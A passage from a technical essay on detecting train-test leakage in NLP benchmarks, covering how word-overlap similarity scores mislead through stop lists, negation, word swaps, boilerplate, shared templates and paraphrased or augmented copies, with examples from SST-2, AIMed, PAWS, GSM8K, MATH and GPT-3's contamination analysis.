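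Class balance would have to change a lot to explain the whole fall on BC3ACT, though. If a classifier is 20 points more accurate on negative items than on positive ones, the share of positives has to rise by about 42 percentage points to lower accuracy by 8.3 points. If the difference in accuracy were larger, a smaller shift would be enough. Reporting accuracy separately for each class within each similarity group would show whether class balance explains the fall.

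The SST-2 result changes with the grouping. In the most similar quarter, about 455 sentences, F1 fell back to 92.8. This quarter includes the 63 sentences with the highest similarities, on which the model did very well, but most of its sentences are less similar to anything in the training set. Partial matches can also mislead in sentiment classification, since short reviews that share the words "good movie" can have opposite labels. The results by quarter don't support the idea that accuracy on SST-2 rises steadily with shared words.

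### Other reasons why similar items score higher

Stratifying by similarity shows where a model does well but doesn't explain why, because test items that resemble training items may be easier for other reasons. For example, a patent passage that follows a standard formula will be similar to many training passages, and may also be easy to annotate correctly because its wording is regular. A model trained on other patents might do just as well on it.

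Length is another possible reason. The SST-2 training data includes many short items because, according to a dataset page on Hugging Face, its creators labelled phrases as well as whole sentences. This gave 76,961 labels in total, compared with 6,920 for sentences alone. A short test sentence can closely match one of these phrases, but a long one can't, because the cosine between a long text and a short phrase inside it is low. The test sentences most similar to the training data are therefore likely to be shorter than average.

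Whether similarity to the training set makes test texts easier depends on the model. In their paper on *Splytters*, a software library for dividing datasets, Larson and Shah (2026) tested a simple classifier on SST-2. One of their methods produced training and test sets so different that another classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly. The sets differed mainly in length, averaging 7.2 words per sentence in training and 15.3 in the test set. Accuracy was the same as with a random split, because the model did about equally well on short and long sentences. A different method, which put the most unusual texts in the test set, lowered accuracy by 29.1 points. Both test sets were unlike their training sets, so dissimilarity alone did not determine how hard they were.

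When the task is to mark names, even the least similar group of sentences can contain names that the model has learned, and the number varies by dataset. *What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?* (Leaman, Islamaj and Lu, 2026) used Jaccard similarity to compare the training and test sets of nine biomedical datasets at several levels. In JNLPBA, the overlap was 35.9% for vocabulary but only 6.6% for exact names. In CellLink, a dataset of cell types, the overlap was 9.1% for exact names and 40.6% for the types themselves, because different names often refer to the same type.

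Copying labels measures more directly how much a similar training item reveals. Kambhatla and colleagues gave each SST-2 evaluation sentence the label of its nearest training sentence, which they found with a general-purpose embedding. The copied label was right 78.9% of the time, compared with 48.9% for random guessing. But copying from a random sample of 500 training items was still right 74.3% of the time. A sample that small is unlikely to contain close copies of many evaluation sentences, so most of the method's success must come from a looser resemblance, such as a similar tone. Kambhatla and colleagues also caution that the type and difficulty of a task may affect how well copying works.

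The pattern also appears outside language. *Refnd* (2026) examines models that predict how strongly peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, act against microbes. With random splits, the correlation between predicted and measured strength averaged 0.664 for a small neural network. In one such split, the correlation was 0.498 for the 231 test peptides whose closest training peptide was at most 50% identical. Here too, peptides unlike the rest may simply be harder to predict.

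Stratifying test items by similarity is still useful. If users expect to apply a model to text unlike its training data, its score on the least similar group is a better guide to its performance there than the overall score, provided the group is large enough. Reporting each group's number of items, average length and class balance would show some of the other differences between the groups.

A second model can help separate the effects of overlap and difficulty. If a model that never saw the training set also does better on the most similar items, those items are probably easier in themselves. If only the trained model does better on them, overlap becomes a more likely explanation. Testing the same items with and without the leaked information, as Singh did with programming tasks, gives stronger evidence.

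### What the document split changes

Splitting AIMed by document comes closer to such an experiment. Under cross-validation, every pair is a test item exactly once however researchers divide the data, so the full set of test items has the same difficulty, length and class balance. The amount of training data also stays roughly the same. The main change is which training items accompany each test item. Similarity groups, by contrast, contain different test items, which can also differ in these properties.

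Shared wording may not explain all of the 13.5-point drop. Keeping documents together also separates the training and test items by topic, writing style and, to some extent, protein names. Any of these could help a model under the random split, and the word-count score captures them only in part. The document split also makes the training data for each test less varied, because the model gets no examples from the test documents. Finally, documents differ in how many interacting pairs they contain, so the class balance of the ten parts can vary more, which affects their F1 scores.

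For most purposes, the test should measure this mixture. Someone who uses a model to find protein interactions in new papers will not have labels for other pairs in those papers. The random split is appropriate only for less common uses, such as completing the annotation of partly labelled documents.

When a benchmark has a single fixed test set, changing the split also changes the test items, which makes the scores harder to compare. *BioDivergence* (2026), a benchmark of contradictions between biomedical abstracts, replaced a split by pairs with one that keeps each article on one side. F1 on the main class of contradictions fell from 0.521 to 0.401, which the paper attributes to overlap between articles in the old split. However, overall accuracy rose, because three rare classes, each with at most seven items in the old test set, had none in the new one. The change in test items could also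 explain some of the fall in F1. A language model with no training on the benchmark scored 0.389 on the new test set, almost as high as the trained model. Comparing that language model's scores on both test sets would show how much the difficulty had changed.

Splitting by document doesn't remove all the overlap either. The remaining similarity of 67.14% in AIMed is about twice the average for BC2GM, although differences in text length and training-set size make the two hard to compare. Training and test documents still come from the same collection, with the same annotators and the same rules for what counts as an interaction. In *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) examined a model that finds one kind of protein interaction. It seemed to rely partly on superficial patterns that were equally common in the training and test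 data, such as how close together the protein names were. Of the interactions it marked in the test set, 62.5% were correct, but when experts checked 30 of its most confident findings in other abstracts, only six were correct.

Results from other text collections support the same caution. Airola and colleagues' system had an AUC of 81.9 on BioInfer, another set of protein interactions, when they trained and tested it on different BioInfer documents, but only 67.7 when they trained it on AIMed. Part of the drop arises because the two datasets were labeled using different definitions of an interaction.

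*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) compared several kinds of split with new samples of similar text in seven language tasks. It measured the share of a simple baseline's errors that each model avoided. In a task where the model had to detect two swapped words in a sentence, the share was 81% with a random split, 71% with a split designed to make the test set as different as possible from the training set, and 45% on new text. These deliberately difficult splits still overestimated performance on new text in four of the seven tasks. In others they underestimated it. For example, a model that predicted emojis did worse than the baseline on the difficult split but beat it on new tweets.

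The choice of split even affected which of two models looked better. Søgaard and colleagues tested a program that labels words by part of speech, with and without a final layer that takes neighbouring labels into account. The version with the layer scored higher on random splits, 0.962 to 0.952, but slightly lower on new text, 0.927 to 0.930. They recommend testing on several independently collected samples where possible, and otherwise on several deliberately uneven splits.

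## High overlap with a different meaning: sentiment, negation and word order

Two texts can share most of their words and mean opposite things. Elangovan and colleagues give an example from SST-2 in which the training item is "good movie ." and the test item is "it 's still not a good movie." They report a similarity of 100% for this pair, the same as for an exact copy. A model that reused the training item's label, presumably positive, would get the test sentence wrong.

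### How the pair comes to score 100%

The score depends on which words the program deletes before it counts. Suppose that it puts both texts in lowercase, discards full stops and treats "'s" as a word. The training text then has two words and the test text has seven. They share "good" and "movie", so the similarity with every word counted is 2/(√2 × √7), or 0.53. Deleting stop words shortens only the test text, which raises the score:

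| Words left in the test sentence | Unigram similarity | Bigram similarity |
|---|---|---|
| it, 's, still, not, a, good, movie | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| still, good, movie | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| good, movie | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The reported 100% is possible only if the program deleted both "still" and "not".

The bigram column assumes that the program forms bigrams after deleting stop words. If it forms them first and then discards every bigram that contains a stop word, the value in the last row is still 1.00, because "good movie" is the only bigram left. Switching to bigrams therefore helps detect the negation only if the program keeps the stop words.

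### Stop lists and the word "not"

Elangovan and colleagues don't name their stop list, and common lists give different scores for this pair. scikit-learn's *stop_words.py*, from version 0.18 of the Python machine-learning library, contains both "not" and "still", so it gives 1.00. The lists from Snowball, a project that publishes language-processing tools, and NLTK, another Python library, contain "not" but lack "still", which appears in Snowball's only in a comment about other common words. Both give 0.82 if the "'s" is also removed. NLTK's list has an entry for a bare "s", as *Stop words with NLTK* shows, but Snowball's doesn't, so a program that uses Snowball's list and counts "'s" as a word would give the pair 0.71.

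Differences like this are typical of stop word lists. Nothman, Qin and Yurchak (2018), in *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages*, compared 52 English lists, which ranged from 24 to 988 words. Of the 2,066 distinct words in these lists, 807 were in only one list and 64 were in more than 80% of them. The scikit-learn list, which included "computer" until 2011, came from a research group in Glasgow, and the library's maintainers did not know how it had been made.

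Scikit-learn's stop-word list includes words that matter more for sentiment than "computer" does, such as "never", "no", "nothing", "sincere" and "empty". "A sincere film" and "an empty film" both reduce to "film", so their similarity is 1. The scikit-learn documentation page *Feature extraction* warns that popular stop-word lists may include words that are highly informative for some tasks.

The spelling of a negation can also change the score. The default tokenizer in scikit-learn splits words at apostrophes and drops tokens of one character, so "isn't" becomes "isn", which is not on the stop list. "This isn't a good movie" therefore has a similarity of 0.82 to "good movie", while "This is not a good movie" has a similarity of 1. Other tokenizers split "isn't" into "is" and "n't". Nothman and colleagues found that most of the 52 stop lists they examined contain "not" but only one contains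 "n't".

Some leakage-detection tools also delete stop words. Deepchecks, a software library for testing datasets and models, has a check for test samples that also occur in the training data. The check removes stop words by default, so if the stop list includes "not", it could report "a good movie" and "not a good movie" as duplicates.

For sentiment data, it is better to take negations off the stop list or to count every word, but neither change solves the problem. If the program keeps "not" and deletes the other stop words, the "good movie" pair still has a similarity of 0.82.

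### Why longer texts hide a negation

The effect of one word on the cosine shrinks as the text gets longer. If an editor adds one new word to a text of n distinct words, the similarity between the original and the edited version is √(n/(n+1)).

Replacing one word in a text of n distinct words, such as changing "gripping" to "tedious", leaves n − 1 words in common. Both vectors have length √n, so their cosine similarity is (n − 1)/n.

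Bigrams are more sensitive to an added word than single words are. Adding a word inside a text of n words breaks one of the n − 1 original bigrams and creates two new ones, so the similarity is (n − 2)/√(n(n − 1)) if no bigram repeats.

| Distinct words in the original | One word added | One word replaced | One word added, compared by bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
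| 20 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

These formulas don't depend on which word the editor adds. Inserting "not" into a 20-word review gives a similarity of 0.98, and so does inserting "really". A cut-off low enough to catch near-duplicates with one extra word will therefore also catch one-word negations. TF-IDF makes the problem slightly worse, because "not" is common and gets a low weight.

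Because unigrams ignore word order, "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" have a similarity of exactly 1, even if the program keeps every stop word. Their bigram similarity is 0 because they share no bigrams, but a swap lowers bigram similarity less in longer texts. In a text of n words, exchanging two words that are neither adjacent nor at the ends changes four of the n − 1 bigrams. The similarity is then (n − 5)/(n − 1), which is 0.56 for ten words and 0.96 for 100.

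### Pairs made by swapping words

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduces a large dataset of reordered sentences to test whether models can recognise paraphrases. One of its examples is the pair "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York".

To make such pairs, a program first labelled the words of a sentence by part of speech and marked the names of people, places and organisations. It then rearranged the words, putting each one only where the label matched, and used a language model to find the most natural order. The program kept the new sentence only if the language model gave it a probability close to or above the original's. About 3% of candidates passed. People then corrected or rejected awkward sentences, and five raters judged whether the two sentences in each pair meant the same thing.

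The program's swapped pairs have a unigram cosine of 1 by design. Raters judged that 67% of those from Quora, a question-and-answer site, and 88% of those from Wikipedia were not paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues made other pairs by translating Wikipedia sentences into German and back, and kept those with a cosine of at least 0.9. About 95% of these were paraphrases. In this dataset, then, pairs with identical counts of each word were less likely to share a meaning than pairs with a looser match.

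That reversal comes from how they made the pairs. In an existing collection of 400,000 question pairs from Quora, about 1,000 pairs contain the same words the same number of times, and roughly 80% of those are paraphrases. Most pairs in the collection are related questions, so the rate could be lower for texts on unrelated subjects. Still, in ordinary text an exact match of word counts is usually a good sign of shared meaning. Errors are more likely in text about routes, comparisons or who did what to whom, where swapping two names produces another sensible sentence.

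In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 tests, BERT trained on the existing Quora pairs classified 90.5% of ordinary test pairs correctly, but only 33.5% of the PAWS pairs from Quora. Answering "paraphrase" every time would have done about as well, since 31.3% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS to 85.0% without lowering it on the ordinary pairs.

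The accuracy of a simpler model that compared bag-of-words encodings rose only from 29.0% to 30.0% with the same additions, although the model used bigrams as well as unigrams. On the Wikipedia pairs its accuracy was 55.8%, the same as the share of those pairs that are not paraphrases. Current models are far more capable than BERT, so its early failure is weak evidence about them, but word counts still have the same limits.

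*ParaFusion* (2024), which introduces another paraphrase dataset, rates the paraphrases in the Wikipedia part of PAWS above those in other datasets and describes the labelled portion as high quality, but it calls a considerable portion of PAWS noisy. The noise may come from a further 656,000 pairs that Zhang and colleagues labelled automatically, treating every swapped pair as different in meaning and every translated pair as a paraphrase.

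### Reviews edited to reverse their sentiment

Film reviews are a hard case for word counts because most of their words are about the film. A review of a heist film will mention the heist, the casino and the cast whether or not the reviewer liked it. The opinion may depend on one adjective, a "not" or a rating at the end.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowd workers to rewrite IMDB reviews so that the sentiment was reversed, the text still made sense and nothing changed unnecessarily. This produced 2,440 pairs of original and edited reviews.

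Many of the edits would hardly affect a similarity score. One worker changed a sentence saying that the world of Atlantis "is fantastic" to say that it "is supposed to be fantastic". With scikit-learn's stop words removed, the original sentence has seven words and the edited one has the same seven plus "supposed", so their similarity is √(7/8), or 0.94. Another worker changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". scikit-learn's default tokenizer drops single digits, so these two phrases have a similarity of 1. Some workers suggested sarcasm by putting words in quotation marks, which most tokenizers discard.

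Protecting a fixed list of opinion words wouldn't catch all such edits, because there are many ways to reverse a review's sentiment, especially if the review is long. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers and compared the positions of the words they changed. The average Jaccard similarity was 25.5%, and it fell from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest.

They then trained classifiers on original reviews, with or without the edited versions. The table gives the percentage of test reviews that two of these classifiers labelled correctly. The support vector machine, a simple classifier, used TF-IDF word weights.

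| Training reviews | Support vector machine, original reviews | Support vector machine, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 originals and their edited versions | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

The support vector machine trained only on original reviews did little better than guessing (50%) on edited ones. Naive Bayes, another simple classifier, did worse than guessing. When Kaushik and colleagues increased its training data from 1,700 to 19,000 original reviews, its accuracy rose from 74.9% to 84.3% on original reviews but fell from 47.3% to 42.8% on edited ones.

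Words unrelated to the reviewer's opinion were part of the cause. The support vector machine treated "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. When the researchers trained it on reviews without the passages that workers had edited, it still labelled 57.8% of the original test reviews correctly, although the remaining text was compatible with either label.

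Training on both versions largely corrected this. The words shared by the two versions then occurred equally often with both labels, so only the words that differed helped tell the labels apart. BERT needed the correction less, perhaps because it had already learned from a large amount of other text.

Opposite-label text can be useful for training without being a near copy of the original. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews loosely with the sentiment reversed. In some settings, adding these rewrites to the training data improved sentiment classifiers more than adding hand-edited reviews did. A similarity check would give the loose rewrites lower scores than near copies.

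*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) uses similar edits for testing only. A contrast set consists of slightly altered versions of a test item, usually with a different correct answer. Researchers familiar with each task wrote contrast sets for ten datasets, mostly taking one to three minutes per example. For 488 IMDB reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the altered versions, and it got both versions right in 77.8% of cases. On a sample, people scored 94.3% for the originals and 93.9% for the altered versions, so the altered reviews weren't noticeably harder to understand.

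These scores are also from early models, but the method can still help investigate a suspected leak. A model that has memorized the label of a leaked review, and responds to its familiar wording, should get the original right and the altered version wrong. That result alone wouldn't prove leakage, because a model that relies on words like "horror" can make the same mistake. A good result doesn't prove that the model understands the task either. Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can reveal errors but can't rule them out, since no one can write every possible variation.

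### Why a different meaning does not rule out leakage

A training item can help with a test item even when the two texts mean different things, so a difference in meaning isn't enough to dismiss a flagged pair as a false alarm. A pair of items from AIMed, the dataset of protein interactions, is an example.

Both items use the same sentence, which names three proteins. It describes one protein's role in suppressing cell growth and then says that the other two may be important in coordinating cell division and DNA repair. Before training, Elangovan and colleagues replaced the names of the two proteins each item is about with PROTEIN1 and PROTEIN2, and the remaining name with PROTEIN. The training question is whether the protein in the first part of the sentence interacts with the last one named, and the test question is whether the two proteins in the second part interact with each other. The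 items have a unigram similarity of 1 even though the questions are different.

This happens with any two items from the same AIMed sentence. Each has one PROTEIN1, one PROTEIN2 and the same number of PROTEINs, so only the order differs. The bigrams differ, but the similarity is still high. With every word counted and hyphens treated as spaces, the sentence has 25 bigrams, 21 of which are the same in both items, giving a similarity of 0.84.

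Elangovan and colleagues don't print the labels of these two items, so the training item might suggest either the right or the wrong answer. Across the whole dataset, however, training on other items from the same documents as the test items seems to raise scores, partly because pairs from one sentence can share a label. BioBERT's F1 was 13.5 points lower when all the items from each document were kept in the same split.

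Bigrams and trigrams show the difference between splitting AIMed at random and splitting it by document more clearly than unigrams do. With the document split, average bigram similarity was 36.07%, down from 82.29% with the random split, and average trigram similarity was 20.77%, down from 73.15%. Both fell by more than half, while unigram similarity fell by less than a third.

Opposite labels don't rule out leakage. If 100 test reviews are training reviews edited to reverse their sentiment, a model that copies the training labels will get them all wrong, but one that recognises the edited reviews and reverses the labels will get them all right. With two possible labels, a training label that is always the opposite of the test label predicts it as well as one that always matches. The training labels don't help predict the test labels only if the two agree about as often as they would by chance.

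Whether a similar training review helps the model depends on how the model uses it. If the model relies on overall similarity, a similar review with the opposite label will push its prediction toward the wrong label and lower its test score. The score is then a poor estimate of performance on new reviews, although this isn't leakage in the usual sense.

The SST-2 results contain a possible trace of this effect. From the precision, recall and accuracy that Elangovan and colleagues report, one can estimate the number of errors of each kind:

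| SST-2 test sentences | Negative sentences labelled positive | Positive sentences labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| Least similar quarter | about 22 | about 11 |
| Most similar quarter | about 28 | about 4 |

Negative sentences that resemble positive training items, as in the "good movie" pair, would add to the errors in the middle column. But the increase is only about six sentences out of roughly 455 in each quarter, which could easily be due to chance.

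A model is more likely to benefit from having trained on a test review's original when the dataset contains many edited pairs, because it can then learn how the versions differ. In Kaushik and colleagues' data, BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that had also memorized the original's label could work out the answer by recognising the edit, without judging the sentiment. Gardner and colleagues keep contrast sets out of the training data because models could similarly learn simple rules from the way people write them.

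As with AIMed, the remedy is to keep every version of a text on the same side of the split, whatever its label. Zhang and colleagues did this for the Wikipedia part of PAWS, where no source sentence appears in more than one of the training, development and test sets.

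## High overlap that gives no answer away: boilerplate, source passages and templates

A training text can repeat part of a test item word for word, with the same meaning, and still not help a model answer it. Some of these false alarms, such as copyright lines, are easy to recognise. Other cases, such as two mathematics problems that share wording but have different names and numbers, are hard to classify even after reading both.

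### Boilerplate

Elangovan and colleagues print all 47 BC2GM test sentences with a similarity of 0.75 or more, next to their closest training sentences. Nine of the 47 are copyright lines, such as "Copyright 1999 Academic Press." Another 16 are fragments like "Biol." and "(1988) J.", most of which seem to come from journal references that a program split at full stops. About 17 look like real copies, and most of those are full sentences about research findings.

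The boilerplate has little effect on the model's F1 score, because a copyright line has no gene names to miss. It hardly changes the average similarity either, because 25 sentences out of 5,000 can raise it by at most half a percentage point. It inflates the number of apparent copies much more, since fewer than half of the 41 sentences with a similarity of exactly 1 copy real content.

### Answer options

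Unrelated multiple-choice questions often have the same options. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. Two algebra questions present different pairs of statements but have the same options ("True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True"), so a search for shared n-grams finds a match.

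These options also raise the cosine considerably, because "true" and "false" each occur four times and so add 16 + 16 = 32 to the dot product. With scikit-learn's default tokenizer and stop list, the two algebra questions have a similarity of 0.81 with their options and 0.62 without them. Two questions on unrelated subjects, each with 16 content words that the other lacks, would still have a similarity of 32/(32 + 16), or 0.67, if both had these options.

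Microsoft researchers made a list of common phrases to ignore when they removed benchmark text from the training data of the language model Phi-4. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) gives some of the entries, including "a true true b false false c true false d false true" and one that looks like a row of letters from an answer key. The procedure treats a training text as contaminated if it shares any 13-word run with a benchmark item, unless the run is on the list. A second step compares seven-word runs without using the list, so shared answer options still count, but it requires a larger part of the text to match.

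Without such a list, a rule based on a single match will flag too much. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) flags every training document that shares one 13-gram with a benchmark item and describes its counts as upper bounds on true leakage. The counts are upper bounds only for verbatim copies, since the search doesn't detect paraphrases.

### Source passages

An item in a reading-comprehension benchmark consists of a passage, a question about it and an answer. The passages often come from Wikipedia or other websites, which language models also train on.

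*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, examines this kind of overlap. The researchers had tried to remove benchmark text before training, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining would have cost too much. They therefore flagged every test item that shared a run of words with the training data and scored GPT-3 separately on the unflagged items. For most benchmarks, including the three below, the run was 13 words long.

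The search flagged more than 90% of the items in QuAC, SQuAD2 and DROP, three reading-comprehension benchmarks. In every match that the researchers inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the question and its answer. These are the F1 scores:

| Benchmark | All items | Flagged items | Unflagged items | Number of unflagged items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 44.3 | 44.3 | 54.1 | 38 of 7,353 |
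| SQuAD2 | 69.8 | 69.9 | 68.4 | 737 of 11,873 |
| DROP | 36.5 | 37.0 | 29.5 | 638 of 9,536 |

If the overlap had raised the scores, GPT-3 should have done worse on the unflagged items. On QuAC it did better, although with only 38 items chance could easily produce a gap that large. On SQuAD2 the difference is small. The lower score on DROP is harder to attribute to chance, even though several questions share each passage, so the 638 items are not independent.

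The paper's explanation for DROP is that the unflagged items come from a slightly different distribution. This is plausible, because a passage with no match in a huge collection of web text is probably unusual in other ways too. The researchers acknowledge they can't be sure that the unflagged items in any benchmark are as difficult as the rest. If they were easier, that could hide a gain from memorization. The researchers consider this unlikely because most differences across their benchmarks were close to zero, and small models, which are less able to memorize, showed similar differences.

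The share of flagged items alone doesn't show what kind of matches a search has found, so someone has to read a sample of them. In other benchmarks, the same search flagged 45% of Winograd, a set of 273 puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and the training data did contain 132 of the puzzles, in a different format. It also flagged a quarter of a German–English translation test, but those matches were mostly snippets of news in one language, without the translation. Another task required GPT-3 to remove symbols inserted into a word. The search ignored such symbols, so it couldn't distinguish the altered word from the original. It flagged 86% of those items, but accuracy was almost the same on flagged items (66.8%) as on unflagged ones (67.1%).

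Having seen a passage in training may still help a model a little. A reading test should measure how well a model uses the text it is given, but a model that already knows the passage can answer partly from memory, which it couldn't do with a company's private documents. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) measured how well GPT-3 and three LLaMA models could predict benchmark passages, compared with Wikipedia text that was probably in their training data and newer text that was not. All four models showed signs of memorizing passages from the reading benchmarks QuAC, SQuAD2 and BoolQ. These measurements covered only the passages, so they don't show whether the models had also memorized the questions and answers. Asking the questions without the passages would give some idea of how many a model can answer from memory.

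### Problems that differ in their numbers

Yang and colleagues found a harder case in GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems. In the test problem, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24, he will be half his dad's age and twice his brother's. In the training problem, Diane is 16, and when she turns 30, she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. Both problems ask for the sum of the other two people's current ages.

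The same formula solves both. If the person is now *C* years old and will be *T* at the later date, the other two will then be 2*T* and *T*/2. Subtracting the *T* − *C* years in between from each gives

2*T* + *T*/2 − 2(*T* − *C*) = *T*/2 + 2*C*

The answer is 12 + 38 = 50 for Emil and 15 + 32 = 47 for Diane. A model could solve the test problem by copying the method from the training problem, but not by copying its answer.

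Word counts are a poor guide to such pairs. With scikit-learn's tokenizer and stop list, these two problems have a similarity of only 0.47, because the names, ages and family relationships differ. If the second problem differed from Emil's only in the two ages, the similarity would be 20/22, or 0.91, and it would be 1 with a tokenizer that drops numbers.

Shared numbers can matter more than shared wording. Abdin and colleagues flagged a training problem that asks how many oarsmen are in a boat if their average weight rises by 1.8 kg when a 71 kg man replaces a 53 kg man. The matching test problem has 10 oarsmen and asks for the new man's weight. The questions are different, but the training problem contains the test answer, 71. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports training problems in which a benchmark answer was an intermediate step in the solution.

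Diane's training problem doesn't give away the answer to Emil's test problem. One view is that training on it is legitimate practice. GSM8K's training set is there for developers to use, and a model still has to recognise the type of problem, put the numbers in the right places and calculate. If users' problems follow the patterns in the training set as often as the test problems do, the test score is a fair estimate of how the model will do on users' problems.

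The other view is that the pattern itself has leaked, because people often treat GSM8K scores as evidence of reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model that has seen three such questions may need to reason to solve a fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by completing a familiar pattern. It refers to training on a benchmark's own training examples as "task contamination", a term from Li and Flanigan's *Task Contamination*. Li and Flanigan used the term when examining scores that developers present as achieved with few or no examples of the task. *Measuring AI Reasoning* considers training on the test items themselves more severe. Yang and colleagues worry that models trained on number-swapped problems will generalize poorly beyond the patterns they have seen, but leave open whether to call this contamination.

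The two views partly reflect different uses of the score. Training on GSM8K's patterns is compatible with a claim that the model can solve similar school problems, but it weakens a claim that the model can reason about unfamiliar ones. To measure how much, researchers could remove Diane's problem from the training data, retrain the model and test it on Emil's. If performance dropped only on problems with that pattern, the result would favour the leakage view. If removing any other problem of similar difficulty had the same effect, the practice view would be more convincing.

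A broader version of this experiment keeps all questions with the same template on one side of the split. Elangovan and colleagues report that So Yeon Min did this with two question-answering datasets and found that models did significantly worse. As with splitting by document, part of the drop may come from less varied training data.

Changing only the numbers in test problems is a common check, but it can't rule out reliance on templates, because a model that had learned a template should do about as well with new numbers. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) describes earlier work in which models scored markedly differently on MATH problems when the numbers were changed. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) cites similar results for GSM-Symbolic, which uses templates to generate new versions of the same questions. A drop in score on the new versions suggests that the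 model had memorized the original problems, or that the new numbers make the arithmetic harder.

Changing a problem's structure is a better test of that. In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) suggest that a model trained on their computer-generated word problems might cope with new numbers but fail if a problem involved three students instead of two. They leave this test for future work.

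Memorizing a problem doesn't necessarily teach a model its template. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026), models scored higher on MATH when their training data contained more leaked copies of the problems, but they solved none of the problems when the numbers were changed. They may have been too weak to apply a template at all, since the largest had only 344 million parameters and models of this size solved almost nothing without the leaked copies. Further training on MATH's separate training set usually made them better at predicting the solutions to the changed problems, which modestly supports the practice view.

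### Comparing the parts separately

Combining a passage and a question into one text can make the similarity score nearly useless. Suppose each passage has 300 content words, each question has 10, and no word occurs twice within an item. Two items with the same passage but questions that share no words have a similarity of 300/310, or 0.97. If the question is the same but the passages share no words, the similarity is only 10/310, or 0.03, although a copied question is much stronger evidence of leakage.

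It is better to compare the question, answer and passage separately and look at which of them match:

| Parts that match | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|
| Passage only | The model has seen the background text but not necessarily the answer |
| Answer only | Weak evidence, especially if the answer is a common word or number |
| Question only | The item may have leaked, so look for its answer in the surrounding text |
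| Question and answer | Strong evidence that the item has leaked |

*K2-Horizon* (2026) divides benchmark items in this way, so that a document containing only the question scores lower than one containing the whole item. *Olmo 3* (2025) also takes the answer and passage into account after finding a match for the question. Xu and colleagues check the question in question-answering benchmarks but the passage in reading-comprehension ones, so their contamination rates for the two types measure different things.

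Instructions, answer options and copyright lines should be removed before the comparison. One way to find them is to look for text that occurs often in the training data. The researchers who prepared GPT-3's training data ignored any 13-word run that matched more than 10 training documents, because most of these runs were common phrases or legal boilerplate. But a popular test question may also appear on more than 10 web pages and be ignored too. Counting how many different benchmark items contain the text is safer, since a set of options may occur in hundreds of items, while a question usually occurs in one.

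Nguyen and colleagues remove exam instructions and other boilerplate with search patterns. They also ignore any 13-word run that a benchmark's training and test sets share. This removes common options, but it also hides shared templates and any test item that has a copy in the benchmark's own training set. Their training data included GSM8K's training set. Their model scored 53% on all of GSM8K's test problems and 54% after they removed 84 flagged ones, so the matches they found probably didn't raise the score. The result doesn't show how much the model gained from training on GSM8K's templates. Researchers studying templates would need to look for them before removing shared text.

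## Leaks that share few words: paraphrases, translations and augmented copies

The MATH benchmark of mathematics problems has its own training set. One test problem is "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" and one training problem is "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" The answer to both is 81. Yang and colleagues found pairs like this for 79 of the 5,000 test problems (1.6%), including this one.

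If a program splits words at hyphens and keeps every word, each question has ten words. The questions share six ("how", "many", "digit", "positive", "are" and "11"), so their similarity is 6/10, or 0.60. The only bigram they share is "how many", so their bigram similarity is 1/9, or 0.11. They share no trigrams.

Two pairs that matter less score much higher than the real leak. Changing "11" to "7" in the test problem gives a similarity of 0.90, although the answer is now 128. The "good movie" pair scores 1 despite its opposite verdicts.

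### Altered copies of mental-health posts

Augmentation can produce reworded copies in bulk. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* describes a collection of 262,276 Reddit posts about anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal ideation. Of these, 149,195 are originals. A program produced the other 113,081 by swapping words for synonyms and deleting words at random, to bring the three smaller classes up to a fixed size. The schizophrenia class had 500 original posts and 34,500 altered copies.

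The researchers split the collection at random, with 80% of the records for training and 10% (26,228) for testing. They checked the test records for leaks in two ways. A word check used MinHash on runs of five words and flagged a test record if its Jaccard similarity to any training record was at least 0.8. A lineage check grouped each original post with all its altered copies and flagged a test record if any other member of its group was in the training set.

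The word check flagged 29.1% of the test records, while the lineage check linked 50.2%. The published counts give this breakdown:

| | Linked to a training record | Not linked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the word check | 7,576 | 46 | 7,622 |
| Passed by the word check | 5,588 | 13,018 | 18,606 |

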